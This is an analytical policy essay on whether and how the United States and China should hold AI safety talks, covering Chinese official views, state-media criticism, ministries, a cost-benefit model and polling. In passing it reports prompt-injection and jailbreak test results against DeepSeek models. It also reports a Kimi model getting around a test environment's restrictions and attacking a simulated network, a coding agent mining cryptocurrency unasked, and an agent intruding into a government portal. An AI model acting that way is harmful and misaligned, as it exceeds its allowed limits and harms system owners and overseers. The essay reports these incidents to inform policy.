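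The best public comparison of AI companies on safety is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, Brakel's employer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked highest. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, ranked below Meta but above xAI. The institute's reviewers gave failing grades to one American company (xAI), one Chinese company (DeepSeek) and one European company (Mistral). So the most careful companies are American, but among the others, nationality is a poor guide to how careful a company is.

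Tests of the models themselves give a less favorable picture of China. In autumn 2025, CAISI tested how easily an outsider could hijack AI agents running on DeepSeek's models by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents would read during an ordinary task. Agents using DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using American models. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, also cites this result. In another part of the evaluation, CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, and DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

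CAISI is part of the government of China's main rival, and the DeepSeek models it tested are now old. But others have found similar weaknesses. The Kimi K2.5 evaluation that MacCarthy and Schonander cite found them in the model's handling of requests about bioweapons. The Chinese think tank that ranked loss of control so low tested coding models and concluded that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

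Kimi K3 avoided answering when HRIC asked it to evaluate Xi or explain what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989. But its safeguards had not stopped it from attacking the British and American testers' simulated network. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because recognising a forbidden topic is easier than telling a criminal from a security tester. Still, it suggests that Moonshot can make a model refuse requests when the government insists, and that the government has insisted much more on politics than on hacking.

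There are some signs of change. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because people might use the model for cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people altered the model once the weights were public. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department by mid-October, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The delay is better evidence of change than the department, because a company that competes by giving its models away loses something by waiting.

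### What Chinese officials fear most

Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks many American experts wrongly assume that China shares their worries. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), he argues that Chinese policymakers fear political and social disorder more than runaway AI. They worry about fake videos of leaders, chatbots that make people dependent, and unrest that could threaten the Party. Chinese companies are working on AI that improves itself, he says, but because they have so little computing power, they expect the decisive moment to be far off, and officials seem to agree.

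The strongest support for Chan comes from the September essay by Chen Yixin, the state security minister, which covers six categories of AI risk. Chen began with political security, warning that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and better monitoring, but not for slower development.

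An Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, however, reports that Chinese laboratories are as focused as their American rivals on creating superintelligence, and that Chinese leaders are finding it harder to ignore the risk of AI going rogue. China has had its own scares. In 2025 Alibaba revealed that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being asked.

Much of this disagreement disappears when we consider officials and laboratories separately. A company can pursue superintelligence as keenly as OpenAI while its government worries mainly about deepfakes. This combination is more worrying than either would be alone, because the laboratories would be working towards a danger that their regulators considered remote.

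The main disagreement is about how soon Chinese officials expect trouble. TC260's new framework counts somewhat against Chan's view, since it says AI is already beginning to speed up its own progress. Chan's article came out within days of the framework and doesn't discuss it. But he reports "limited signs" that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, and the framework could be another. The binding rules still fit his view better.

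Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that China's own progress is the problem. On the Trivium China Podcast, she suggested that a major security incident might persuade Beijing to restrict open-weight models. But she expects Beijing would close itself off and not share what had happened, based on how it handled COVID-19.

This is a serious problem for the incident channel, and greater Chinese concern about AI would not solve it. A government can hide an accident because the accident frightens it. This is another reason to expect the channel to work better for accidents that start in America.

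### Which evidence costs enough to believe

The most credible evidence that China takes catastrophic AI risk seriously would be a decision to give up speed, money or secrecy that made little sense unless the government feared the danger. China's existing registration rules show that the government is willing to make companies wait, but they are weak evidence that it fears catastrophe, since most of the tests concern content.

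Restrictions on exporting AI models are weak evidence that China takes catastrophic risk seriously, because a government that cared only about keeping its technology would impose them too. It would do so even though they would limit the spread of Chinese technology abroad. When Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering such restrictions, officials were also discussing whether to make it an offence to leak Chinese AI technology, according to RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). New export controls had appeared by late October, but according to Concordia AI's newsletter, they did not mean the end of open-weight models.

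Z.ai's delay is the best example so far, but it isn't the kind of sacrifice that would count against McGuire's theory. The delay was temporary, and there is no public sign that the government asked for it. It was also good advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release tells customers how powerful it is.

The same suspicion applies to American companies. Withholding Mythos cost Anthropic sales but also made the model famous. Washington's June restrictions on two newer Anthropic models followed a report that researchers had got past the safeguards on one of them. The restrictions were costly for an American company, but because they were a ban on foreigners, they are better evidence that Washington fears other countries than that it fears the models.

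Before the September summit, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and called efforts to constrain it a "sick conspiracy". A Chinese official who judged the United States by its president's words would conclude that it worries less about catastrophic risk than China does. That would be unfair to the American companies that publish more of their safety testing than most Chinese ones. But neither national government is publicly known to require a company to show that it can keep control of a frontier model before releasing it.

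## The Chinese debate about talking to the United States

Xi Jinping agreed to the AI dialogue himself, so a Chinese commentator who publicly called it a mistake would be contradicting him. The debate in China is therefore mostly about what to ask for and what to fear, rather than whether to talk. Some scholars want practical cooperation soon because they think an AI accident in either country would endanger both. State media and the security minister suspect that Americans bring up safety to hold China back. Others would cooperate if China had an equal say in the rules, or if Washington eased its chip controls.

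### Why some Chinese experts want talks

Several of the leading advocates are close to the government but don't run its AI policy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister and the founding chair of CISS, the international security centre at Tsinghua University where Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao work.

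They mainly argue that the danger is shared. At the end of April 2026, Xue and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, joined a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill. Its theme was that advanced AI creates risks no country can manage alone, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

In the most specific version of this argument, Xiao warns that even a small fault could become a crisis for both countries if the resulting accident were mistaken for an attack. She suggests that the relevant agencies start by naming emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. These contact points would be much more limited than the standing body that Godek and Elmgren propose, but officials could set them up quickly.

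Fu made a broader case in Beijing in November 2019, years before the accidents of 2026. In a speech on a panel with Henry Kissinger, she recalled that Washington and Moscow had accepted some restraint only after several crises, some of which threatened to destroy humanity. She asked whether the world needed an even bigger crisis to find the right path. She hoped to avoid McGuire's third option, waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. Fu thought then that superintelligence was still far off. By February 2026 she was urging cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, aisafetychina reported.

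Advocates also hope that contact will make American policy more predictable. Xiao and three guests, one of them from Alibaba's research institute, discussed this in CISS's May podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026). Predictability would help a Chinese company that doesn't know which chips it can rent next year. The November chip rule suggests that the dialogue has not yet made policy much more predictable, though more meetings might not have helped while Trump's cabinet was fighting over chip policy.

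The Chinese advocates of talks want to discuss a wide range of subjects. Xiao wants the two governments to identify types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and to explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She thinks they could most easily show goodwill on child protection, jobs and education. Sun would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and would add climate change and public health to the agenda. An American who worries mainly about loss of control would consider much of this irrelevant. The easy subjects might keep officials meeting, but they would also let both governments announce progress without discussing the dangers that make talks worthwhile.

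Chinese experts have not been good at predicting which subjects the two governments could make progress on. After the Woodside summit in 2023, Tsinghua researchers wrote that they expected discussions of crime, terrorism and social problems to be more productive than discussions of defence (*What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, translated by CSIS). Since then the governments have agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons and, if Bessent is right, a principle for military decisions, but they have announced no joint work on AI-enabled crime or terrorism.

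Chinese and American advocates also judge the 2024 Geneva meeting differently. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun 2026) calls it "a cautious but meaningful step", whereas Ryan Hass called the American side's effort "shambolic". Sun considers it an achievement that AI became a regular subject of official dialogue. However, the two governments then held no second session for more than two years.

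### Safety as a pretext for containment

Before the September session, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, The Korea Times reported. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. The United States wants to stay ahead of China in AI.
2. Washington has already used one reasonable concern, national security, to justify blacklists and chip controls.
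3. The country that writes the safety rules can write them so that its rivals fall further behind.
4. Washington will therefore probably use AI safety in the same way.

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for slower development, seemed to confirm all this. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him. Two days later, a China Daily editorial called their statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. The editorial compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Another China Daily article described Amodei's proposal as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast.

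The critics were right that Amodei's plan would hold China back. He had openly asked for tighter chip controls and a lead "as large as possible". That doesn't mean he invented the danger, since a person can sincerely fear a technology and also want to keep it from a rival.

Chinese state media had been more open to going slowly when the idea came from a Chinese scientist. In February, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with Zeng Yi whose headline continued "Better slow than sorry". The interview was prompted by an open letter calling for a temporary ban on developing superintelligence, and in it Zeng explained to a commentator from the Communist Party's main newspaper why safety should come first. One interview is weak evidence, and China Daily noted that the views were not necessarily its own. Still, the interview suggests that the September editorials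 objected less to slowing down than to who proposed it and on what terms.

The critics also say that the danger comes mainly from America. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published his essay on 13 September in the magazine China Cyberspace. He put political dangers first, but he also warned that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI for "large-scale espionage" and cited the use of AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. NDTV's *Explained* reported that he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

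央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) (roughly, "A turning point for China and the US on AI?"), a CCTV programme broadcast after the Washington summit, also took its examples from America. One was a CNN report that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because of a mistaken AI-assisted intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Another was the intrusion into the Australian government portal. OpenAI's agent got in during June, and OpenAI noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September.

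These complaints don't fit together well. China's foreign ministry suggested that Americans who warn about powerful models are simply spreading fear, but the warnings have some basis if Mythos could endanger Chinese power grids. The best way to reconcile the two complaints is that Chen mostly fears what American spies and hackers will do with AI, while Amodei also fears what AI will do by itself, so Beijing can take the first fear seriously and dismiss the second. A warning line is not much use against a deliberate attack, which gives Chen less reason than Xiao to want talks. Chen recommended stronger defences at home and more international cooperation, especially with developing countries. He did not mention AI talks with the United States, although Xi was due in Washington eleven days later.

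Many people in China also doubt American warnings because they trust the state to control technology. According to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, the New York Times reported that they expect the authorities to deal with a rogue AI by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. This confidence has some basis, since the same government locked down whole cities during the pandemic. But if the danger comes from American laboratories, as the critics say, Beijing would need Washington's help to shut down the servers.

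The deepest objection is that falling behind is more dangerous than AI itself. In April Chen had already listed great-power competition over technology among six kinds of threat to China, alongside terrorism and espionage, according to Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reported that he described military AI as a major front in that competition.

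China's leaders have acted on a fear of falling behind before. They cracked down on the country's technology companies from 2020 to 2022. According to Sheehan, they reconsidered the balance between controlling those companies and helping them grow after ChatGPT showed how far behind China was. A government that loosened its control over its companies to catch up would be reluctant to slow them down at America's request.

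### Supporters with conditions

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University agrees with the advocates about the danger and with the critics about the risk of unfair rules. She sees a paradox in the rivalry, because the harder each country seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become. In aisafetychina's summary of her views, she sets three conditions for cooperation:

- Both sides must share information about incidents and testing, and China won't accept "being folded passively" into rules that Washington defines alone.
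- The talks must stick to high-risk subjects, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and not become an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.
- Developing countries must have a say.

Conditional supporters in America could easily accept the narrow agenda. Equal exchange is harder for them to accept, since some of the testing methods that Cai wants to share could also help Chinese laboratories build better models. The third condition suits work on global standards better than it suits an incident channel, because neither government would admit to a security failure with dozens of other countries listening.

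Liu Chong of CICIR, the Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, wants the two countries to share terms for describing AI risks, but not technology. This is about the safest form of cooperation available, and unofficial groups have been trying it. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the Tsinghua and Brookings teams proposed 20 terms and exchanged definitions of nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Each side still wrote its own definitions, even though this was their twelfth round of talks on AI, so officials will probably be slow to agree on what counts as an "incident".

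CICIR was more ambitious in May, when it argued that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead the world towards effective AI governance. Four months later, the head of the intelligence ministry linked to CICIR left the United States out when he wrote about international cooperation. Both views may exist within the ministry, or the think tank and the minister may have been writing for different readers.

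Beijing has often made talks depend on looser chip controls, and there is a reasonable case for linking the two. Safety testing uses computing power, which Chinese laboratories are short of, and a government that restricts a rival's chips is in a weak position to ask that rival for extra testing. McGuire would reply that Chinese laboratories would use better chips mostly to build more capable models, and that neither side could easily check how much computing time a laboratory spent on safety.

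### Where the comparison with America fails

Many of the Chinese arguments resemble American ones. Sceptics in each country suspect the other government of using safety talks to get ahead in AI, and fear that only their own companies would obey new rules. Bessent said that America can't pause because China won't, and the Chinese government is wary of rules that would not apply to American firms.

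But China is behind, and this changes what a fair agreement looks like. Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind and both countries agree to develop AI at half their present speed. Chinese laboratories would then need sixteen months to reach today's American level, so an equal slowdown would make the American lead last twice as long. If both countries stopped, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted.

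Unlike a slowdown, a ceiling on how capable models may become would let Chinese laboratories catch up. American laboratories would reach the ceiling first and stop, and Chinese ones would reach it eight months later. So China should prefer a ceiling and the United States should prefer a slowdown, even if they agree completely about the danger. Amodei proposed a slowdown along with chip controls, which would slow China more than America. A Chinese official could therefore agree with everything he wrote about runaway AI and still reject the plan.

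The two countries also have different interests in open-weight models. Developers have built about 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face from Chinese originals, according to the Trivium China Podcast, so open release is one of the main ways Chinese AI gains influence abroad. Chinese developers also present it as a safety measure, because security teams can inspect the models and use them for defence. For example, NDTV reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the July intrusion after more restricted American models proved less useful. If Washington asks Beijing to stop publishing powerful models, as Mallaby wants, it will be asking the weaker competitor to give up one of its best means of competing. Washington would also have to answer the objection that an open-weight model made the most famous AI accident so far easier to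 investigate.

Critics of the talks also have more political freedom in the United States, where a senator can tell the president to cancel them. Chen and the state newspapers could attack Amodei as harshly as they liked, but they could not as easily attack the dialogue after Xi had approved it. The China Daily editorial even objected to China being left out, complaining that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

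### Which ministries have a stake

Several Chinese ministries deal with AI, and they would want different things from talks. The account of their roles below comes from Sheehan, who warns that rivalries inside the Chinese government are very hard to judge from outside. Their interests are inferred from those roles and from what officials have said.

| Body | Role in AI policy | Likely interest in talks |
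|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Writes and enforces most binding rules | Comparing tests without exposing censorship to scrutiny |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and coordinates AI policy | Growth and more computing power |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises top leaders on science | Learning where frontier AI is heading |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes industrial uses and sets standards | Standards that Chinese companies can meet |
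| Foreign ministry | Leads AI diplomacy | Stable relations and a central role for the United Nations |
| Commerce ministry | Handles export controls | Fewer American restrictions |
| Ministry of State Security | Gathers intelligence and helps test for cyber weaknesses | Protection from American models and spies |

The leadership gave the planning commission its coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared but never announced the role, and outsiders don't know how well the coordination works. Sheehan also finds that the Chinese officials who are best at dealing with Americans often have little power, and that powerful officials often lack the experience or desire to deal with them.

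These divisions may help explain why Beijing has been slow to say what it wants. Publicly demanding chips would please the commerce ministry but could ruin a meeting that the foreign ministry wanted. As long as Beijing publishes no aims, it doesn't have to settle this disagreement.

Before the September summit, Hindustan Times reported that China was also reluctant to commit to formal talks until the United States clarified its goals, and the Trump administration was divided over how to regulate AI. China wanted an equal say in deciding what counts as a threat. Beijing fears rules written in Washington, but its caution makes it easier for Washington to write them. Xiao points out that because Beijing has published no clear agenda, Americans have supplied many of the proposed subjects.

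Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks the Communist Party may be ready to set up a "leading group" on AI, the kind of committee it uses to centralise decisions that involve several ministries. Xi often chairs such groups. A leading group would give American officials a better idea of whom to negotiate with, though it might make Chinese delegates even less willing to depart from their instructions.

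### Signs of movement

One government adviser thought Beijing might no longer need to link talks to chips, and this is the clearest of the possible changes. The Shenzhen summit offers some support for the adviser's view, since the official Chinese summary left out chips even though the commerce ministry had just protested against the new rule. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the summary quoted Xi as saying the two countries should manage differences they can't yet resolve and keep them from escalating. Beijing may have begun to leave chips to its trade officials so that the leaders can discuss safety separately.

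However, Xi may have raised the subject in private. He also had a reason to avoid a public quarrel, because Trump had told Fox News that week that the United States could allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. If China expects to get the chips by waiting, Xi's public silence does not show that it has stopped caring about them. It would be better evidence of change if Chinese officials attended a session devoted to AI soon after a new American restriction and did not mention it.

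Chinese officials have also become more worried about some of the dangers Americans want to discuss. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported that the hacking ability of the best models was making Beijing see AI as a security problem. Officials have signalled they are open to sharing information about accidents, according to Hindustan Times. This could make it easier to agree on the incident channel, although officials who see AI as a security problem may also keep more information about it secret.

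State media became friendlier once the leaders had made a deal. Yuyuan Tantian had warned about containment before the September summit, but on 5 October CCTV News (央视新闻) called the incident channel an important breakthrough and compared it to the US-Soviet hotline of 1963. It also quoted Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, as saying that he understood the channel was already operating. Neither government has confirmed this, and in November AFP still expected Trump and Xi to try to bring the hotline "closer to fruition", as The Straits Times reported.

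The change of tone is weak evidence that anyone at CCTV had changed their mind. Its journalists could oppose Amodei's slowdown and welcome a telephone line without contradicting themselves, and they would have been expected to praise an agreement that Xi had just made.

### How far to trust the published debate

Chinese scholars can influence policy, so their articles are worth reading. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes this case, using Sheehan's idea that a "world of ideas" helps inspire and frame decisions in Beijing. But these scholars work within limits set by the Party, and foreigners can't easily tell which opinions an author left out.

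Many of the friendliest articles are also meant for foreign readers. Xiao wrote her September article in English for the American magazine Foreign Policy, and CISS's Chinese translation is marked as being for reference only. Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* is also for an international audience. An author who wants to reassure Americans will stress shared dangers more than one who is trying to persuade the Ministry of State Security.

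The advocates do make some of the same points at home, so their concern about shared risks is not only meant for foreign audiences. In March 2026 CISS published a report in Chinese on how terrorists and criminals might misuse AI, with a chapter on whether China and the United States could prevent it. Xue discussed the risks of AI and China's responsibility for governing it in a July interview with People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, according to Pekingnology. But CISS also has an interest in dialogue, because its scholars would lose influence if both governments gave up on talking. It had held 14 rounds of AI talks with Brookings by June, according to the Chinese edition of CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

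Most Americans know Chen's essay and the Yuyuan Tantian post only from short translated quotations in the English-language press, which tends to choose the most striking lines. Campaigners also quote selectively. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, collects statements in which Chinese leaders and experts favour coordination. An opponent of talks could compile an equally long memo from Chinese editorials about hegemony and containment.

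Outsiders mostly learn second-hand what Chinese officials say in private. The claim that Beijing cares less about chips comes from one anonymous adviser, and Beall and Mallaby rely on conversations with people who knew they were speaking to influential Americans. Such people might exaggerate their interest in safety to encourage an agreement, or their confidence to discourage new sanctions.

One way to correct for this is to give more weight to statements that don't serve the speaker's obvious purpose. Any advocate of dialogue would tell Americans, as Xiao does, that AI risks cross borders. But she also tells them that her own government has failed to set out a clear agenda. That is probably a real problem, because admitting it is awkward for Beijing and doesn't make the talks look more promising.

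## The beliefs that decide the question

A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. Senator Blumenthal doubts the AI dialogue because he distrusts China and fears theft. His distrust is a crux if proof that Beijing keeps its agreements would lead him to support talks, but not if he would still oppose them because of theft, however strongly he distrusts China.

A belief can be a crux for one person but not for another, or for someone's view of a treaty but not of a hotline. If two people argue about something that isn't a crux for either of them, they may learn a lot, but neither will change their mind about talks.

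### Comparing what talks gain and what they cost

A simple comparison helps to find the cruxes. Talks are worth holding if

p × e × L > D × V + T

Here p is the chance of an AI disaster that crosses borders, L is the loss it would cause, and e is the share of that loss that talks would avert, either by making the disaster less likely or by limiting the damage. D is the months of lead the United States gives up by talking, V is the value of a month of lead, and T is the harm from what leaks.

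The numbers below are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| | Advocate | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Loss (L) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the loss averted (e) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Months of lead given up (D) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Value of a month (V) | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of leaks (T) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gain from talks | 5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of talks | 1.5 | 6 |
| Result | +3.5 | −5.5 |

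The advocate and the opponent agree about how likely the disaster is, how bad it would be and how much the lead is worth. They disagree about what talks achieve and how much they shorten the lead. The advocate thinks talks shorten it by about a day and a half, while the opponent thinks they shorten it by about a week.

For the advocate, talks break even when e is 1.5%, so they could be much less useful than the advocate expects and still be worth holding. The opponent's break-even value is 6%, which is higher than even the advocate's estimate. If the opponent accepted that estimate, the opponent's result would improve only from −5.5 to −1. It would rise to +3 if the opponent also accepted that talks would reduce the lead very little.

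The opponent has an easier job, because the advocate has two cruxes, e and D. Adopting the opponent's estimate of e would lower the advocate's result to −1, and adopting the opponent's estimate of D instead would lower it to −0.5. Leakage isn't a crux for either of them at these values, because swapping their estimates of T would leave the advocate at +3 and the opponent at −5.

With these numbers, the advocates' common tactic of describing how dangerous AI is can't persuade the opponent, because p would have to be 120% before the opponent supported talks. This may be why some people can accept every alarming report about runaway agents and still see no reason to talk to Beijing. The advocate would stop supporting talks if p fell below 3%.

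A higher estimate of the loss could persuade the opponent, but only if L were 12,000 instead of 1,000. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when self-interest would lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, argues that the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is rising and that the room for cooperation is growing with it. It also warns that greater concern among researchers and the public does not necessarily change policy. One reason could be that many officials, like this opponent, agree about the danger but think talks would avert almost none of it.

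### What the comparison leaves out

The formula treats the six quantities as independent, but they affect each other. A longer lead could lower p if companies used it to be careful, and moral hazard among politicians could even make e negative. D could also be negative if talks delayed Chinese development more than American development.

The formula omits prestige, so someone who thinks Beijing gains a lot of it from talks should add that drawback to the right side. The value of e should include only what talks add beyond what Washington could do alone. If publishing safety research would give Chinese laboratories most of the benefit of talks, as the Center for American Progress suggests it might, e is smaller than it first appears.

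The formula also leaves out what a government learns by trying. An early session might show whether Chinese officials take warnings seriously, which would help Washington decide whether to hold more. But a trial is useful only if some possible result would change the decision. The opponent in the table would still reject talks after learning that e is 5%, because their drawbacks would still outweigh their benefits.

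The biggest difficulty is with very large losses. If L stands for human extinction, someone could reasonably set it at a million, and then even the opponent's e of 0.5% makes talks worth 500, which easily outweighs their downside. But an opponent who agrees with Aschenbrenner about superintelligence can likewise set V, the value of a month of lead, enormously high. Once both sides do this, the answer depends almost entirely on which catastrophe each person fears more, and small errors in e or D can reverse it.

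### Which beliefs matter for which kind of engagement

The result of the comparison also depends on the kind of engagement. An incident channel hardly affects how fast anyone develops AI, so D is close to zero. If the channel averts 0.5% of the loss and leaks information worth 0.2 (again, invented numbers), its net value is +0.3 even under the opponent's assumptions. The table below applies this reasoning to five beliefs that people in the debate often treat as decisive. The entries are judgements, and "Yes" means that changing the belief could easily change a reasonable person's conclusion about that kind of engagement.

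| Belief | Track II | Official dialogue | Incident channel | Shared testing practice | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is near | No | Somewhat | No | Somewhat | Yes |
| The American lead can last | No | No | No | Somewhat | Yes |
| Talks drift into limits | No | Yes | Somewhat | Yes | No |
| China acts in good faith | No | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Yes |
| Valuable secrets leak | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Yes | Somewhat |

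**Nearness of the danger.** In May the Carnegie Endowment expected that Chinese models would "soon" match the American ones that had just found security holes experts had missed for decades. Whether that takes months or years matters a great deal for a cap on training new models, because the drawbacks of a cap begin immediately. It matters much less for the incident channel, since AI agents have already broken into other people's systems. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy can still want a way to explain the next intrusion. Track II meetings cost little enough to be worth holding even if the danger is decades away.

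**Durability of the lead.** If the United States can keep a long lead, it may give up something valuable by agreeing to limits on both countries. It gives up much less if China will catch up within a year or two whatever Washington does. The lead's durability matters less for a shared testing method, where the concern is that the method might save a Chinese laboratory some months, which matters only if there is a lead to protect. It hardly matters for the incident channel, which would take away almost none of the lead.

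**Drift into limits.** The belief that talks will drift into binding limits matters most for official dialogue and shared testing, which someone might accept on their own but refuse as steps towards a treaty. It doesn't matter for the limits themselves, because a person considering a treaty can judge it directly. R Street's fear of drift has some basis in what advocates propose. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to define the kind of "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow AI development. It says the definition should start narrow but "could be expanded over time". A supporter could reply that a written definition makes it harder to widen the agenda quietly. That would reassure an opponent only if widening it required a public decision, such as a vote in Congress.

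**Good faith.** Each country sees the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). How much this matters depends on what Washington loses if Beijing is insincere. Suppose mutual limits would avert 20% of the loss if China complied but shorten the US lead by two months if it cheated, and that leaks would subtract 1 either way. With p, L and V as before, the limits are worth +19 if China complies and −41 if it cheats, so Washington would need to be more than 68% confident of compliance to expect a gain. By contrast, if China never answers a call on the incident channel, the United States loses only 0.2, from leaks.

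This is why several supporters of dialogue have stopped asking for trust. Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Korea Times that the aim should be to let each side see enough of what the other fears and what it is doing about it. She quotes Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, who says that without this, leaders "will understandably assume the worst". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. Even an insincere government could learn from that conversation, though it might also use it to mislead.

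It also matters whose good faith is in question. In 2024 China did not join the governments' statement at an AI summit in Seoul, but the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the companies' pledges there, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). The engineers' honesty may matter more than the foreign ministry's in an exchange on testing, but the ministry's matters more for binding limits, because a company can't keep a promise that its government orders it to break.

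**Leakage.** Leaks matter most in shared testing, because the experts would be explaining methods. The risk from an unofficial (Track II) meeting depends on how much it adds to the contact that already exists. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, including papers on AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Most American safety research still has no foreign co-authors, so more could still leak. But an opponent who would cancel a Track II conference because of leaks should also explain why the joint papers may continue.

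No belief in the table has a clear "Yes" for the incident channel. The most important doubts about the channel are more practical: whether the American company notices that its agents have escaped, and whether the Chinese officer who picks up the phone has permission to talk. Two people who agreed on those two points could agree about the channel even if they disagreed about superintelligence, the lead and the Communist Party's intentions. Judging binding limits, by contrast, would require being right about several large questions at once.

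### What Americans tell pollsters

Opinion polls give some idea of what a president could promise and keep promising, though they can't show whether talks work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, and ReThink Media commissioned the poll most directly about working with China. The polling firm YouGov questioned 1,000 registered voters between 10 and 14 September 2026, shortly before that month's summit. The Hong Kong news agency China Review News reported that 79% said working with China to reduce catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI development and bioterrorism served American national security. About three quarters of Republicans supported cooperation, and support was higher among Democrats.

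In the same poll, 85% said the United States should manage AI's risks responsibly and work with China to reduce them, rather than prioritize advancing AI as fast as possible. The agency published the questions in Chinese, so the English wording may have been slightly different. As reported, the question had no answer for a voter who wanted careful development at home but no dealings with Beijing, and such a voter would probably have chosen cooperation. The 79% question covered nuclear weapons and bioterrorism as well as AI, and neither question mentioned leaks or a smaller lead.

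Pollsters have more often asked Americans to choose between caution and speed without mentioning talks. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported an early poll of this kind by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development. Gallup offered a similar choice, as did the Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

| Poll | Sample | Cautious answer | Faster answer |
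|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | Use the American lead to impose safety limits on every country: 50% | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China: 23% |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security: 80% | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules: 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |

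More respondents chose caution than speed each time, even when the question named China as the reason to hurry. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) also found that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules, even at the risk of losing the American lead. But in an older survey by America's New Majority Project, which has a partisan sponsor, describing the threat from China raised support for rapid development by 14 points, though only a minority supported it even then.

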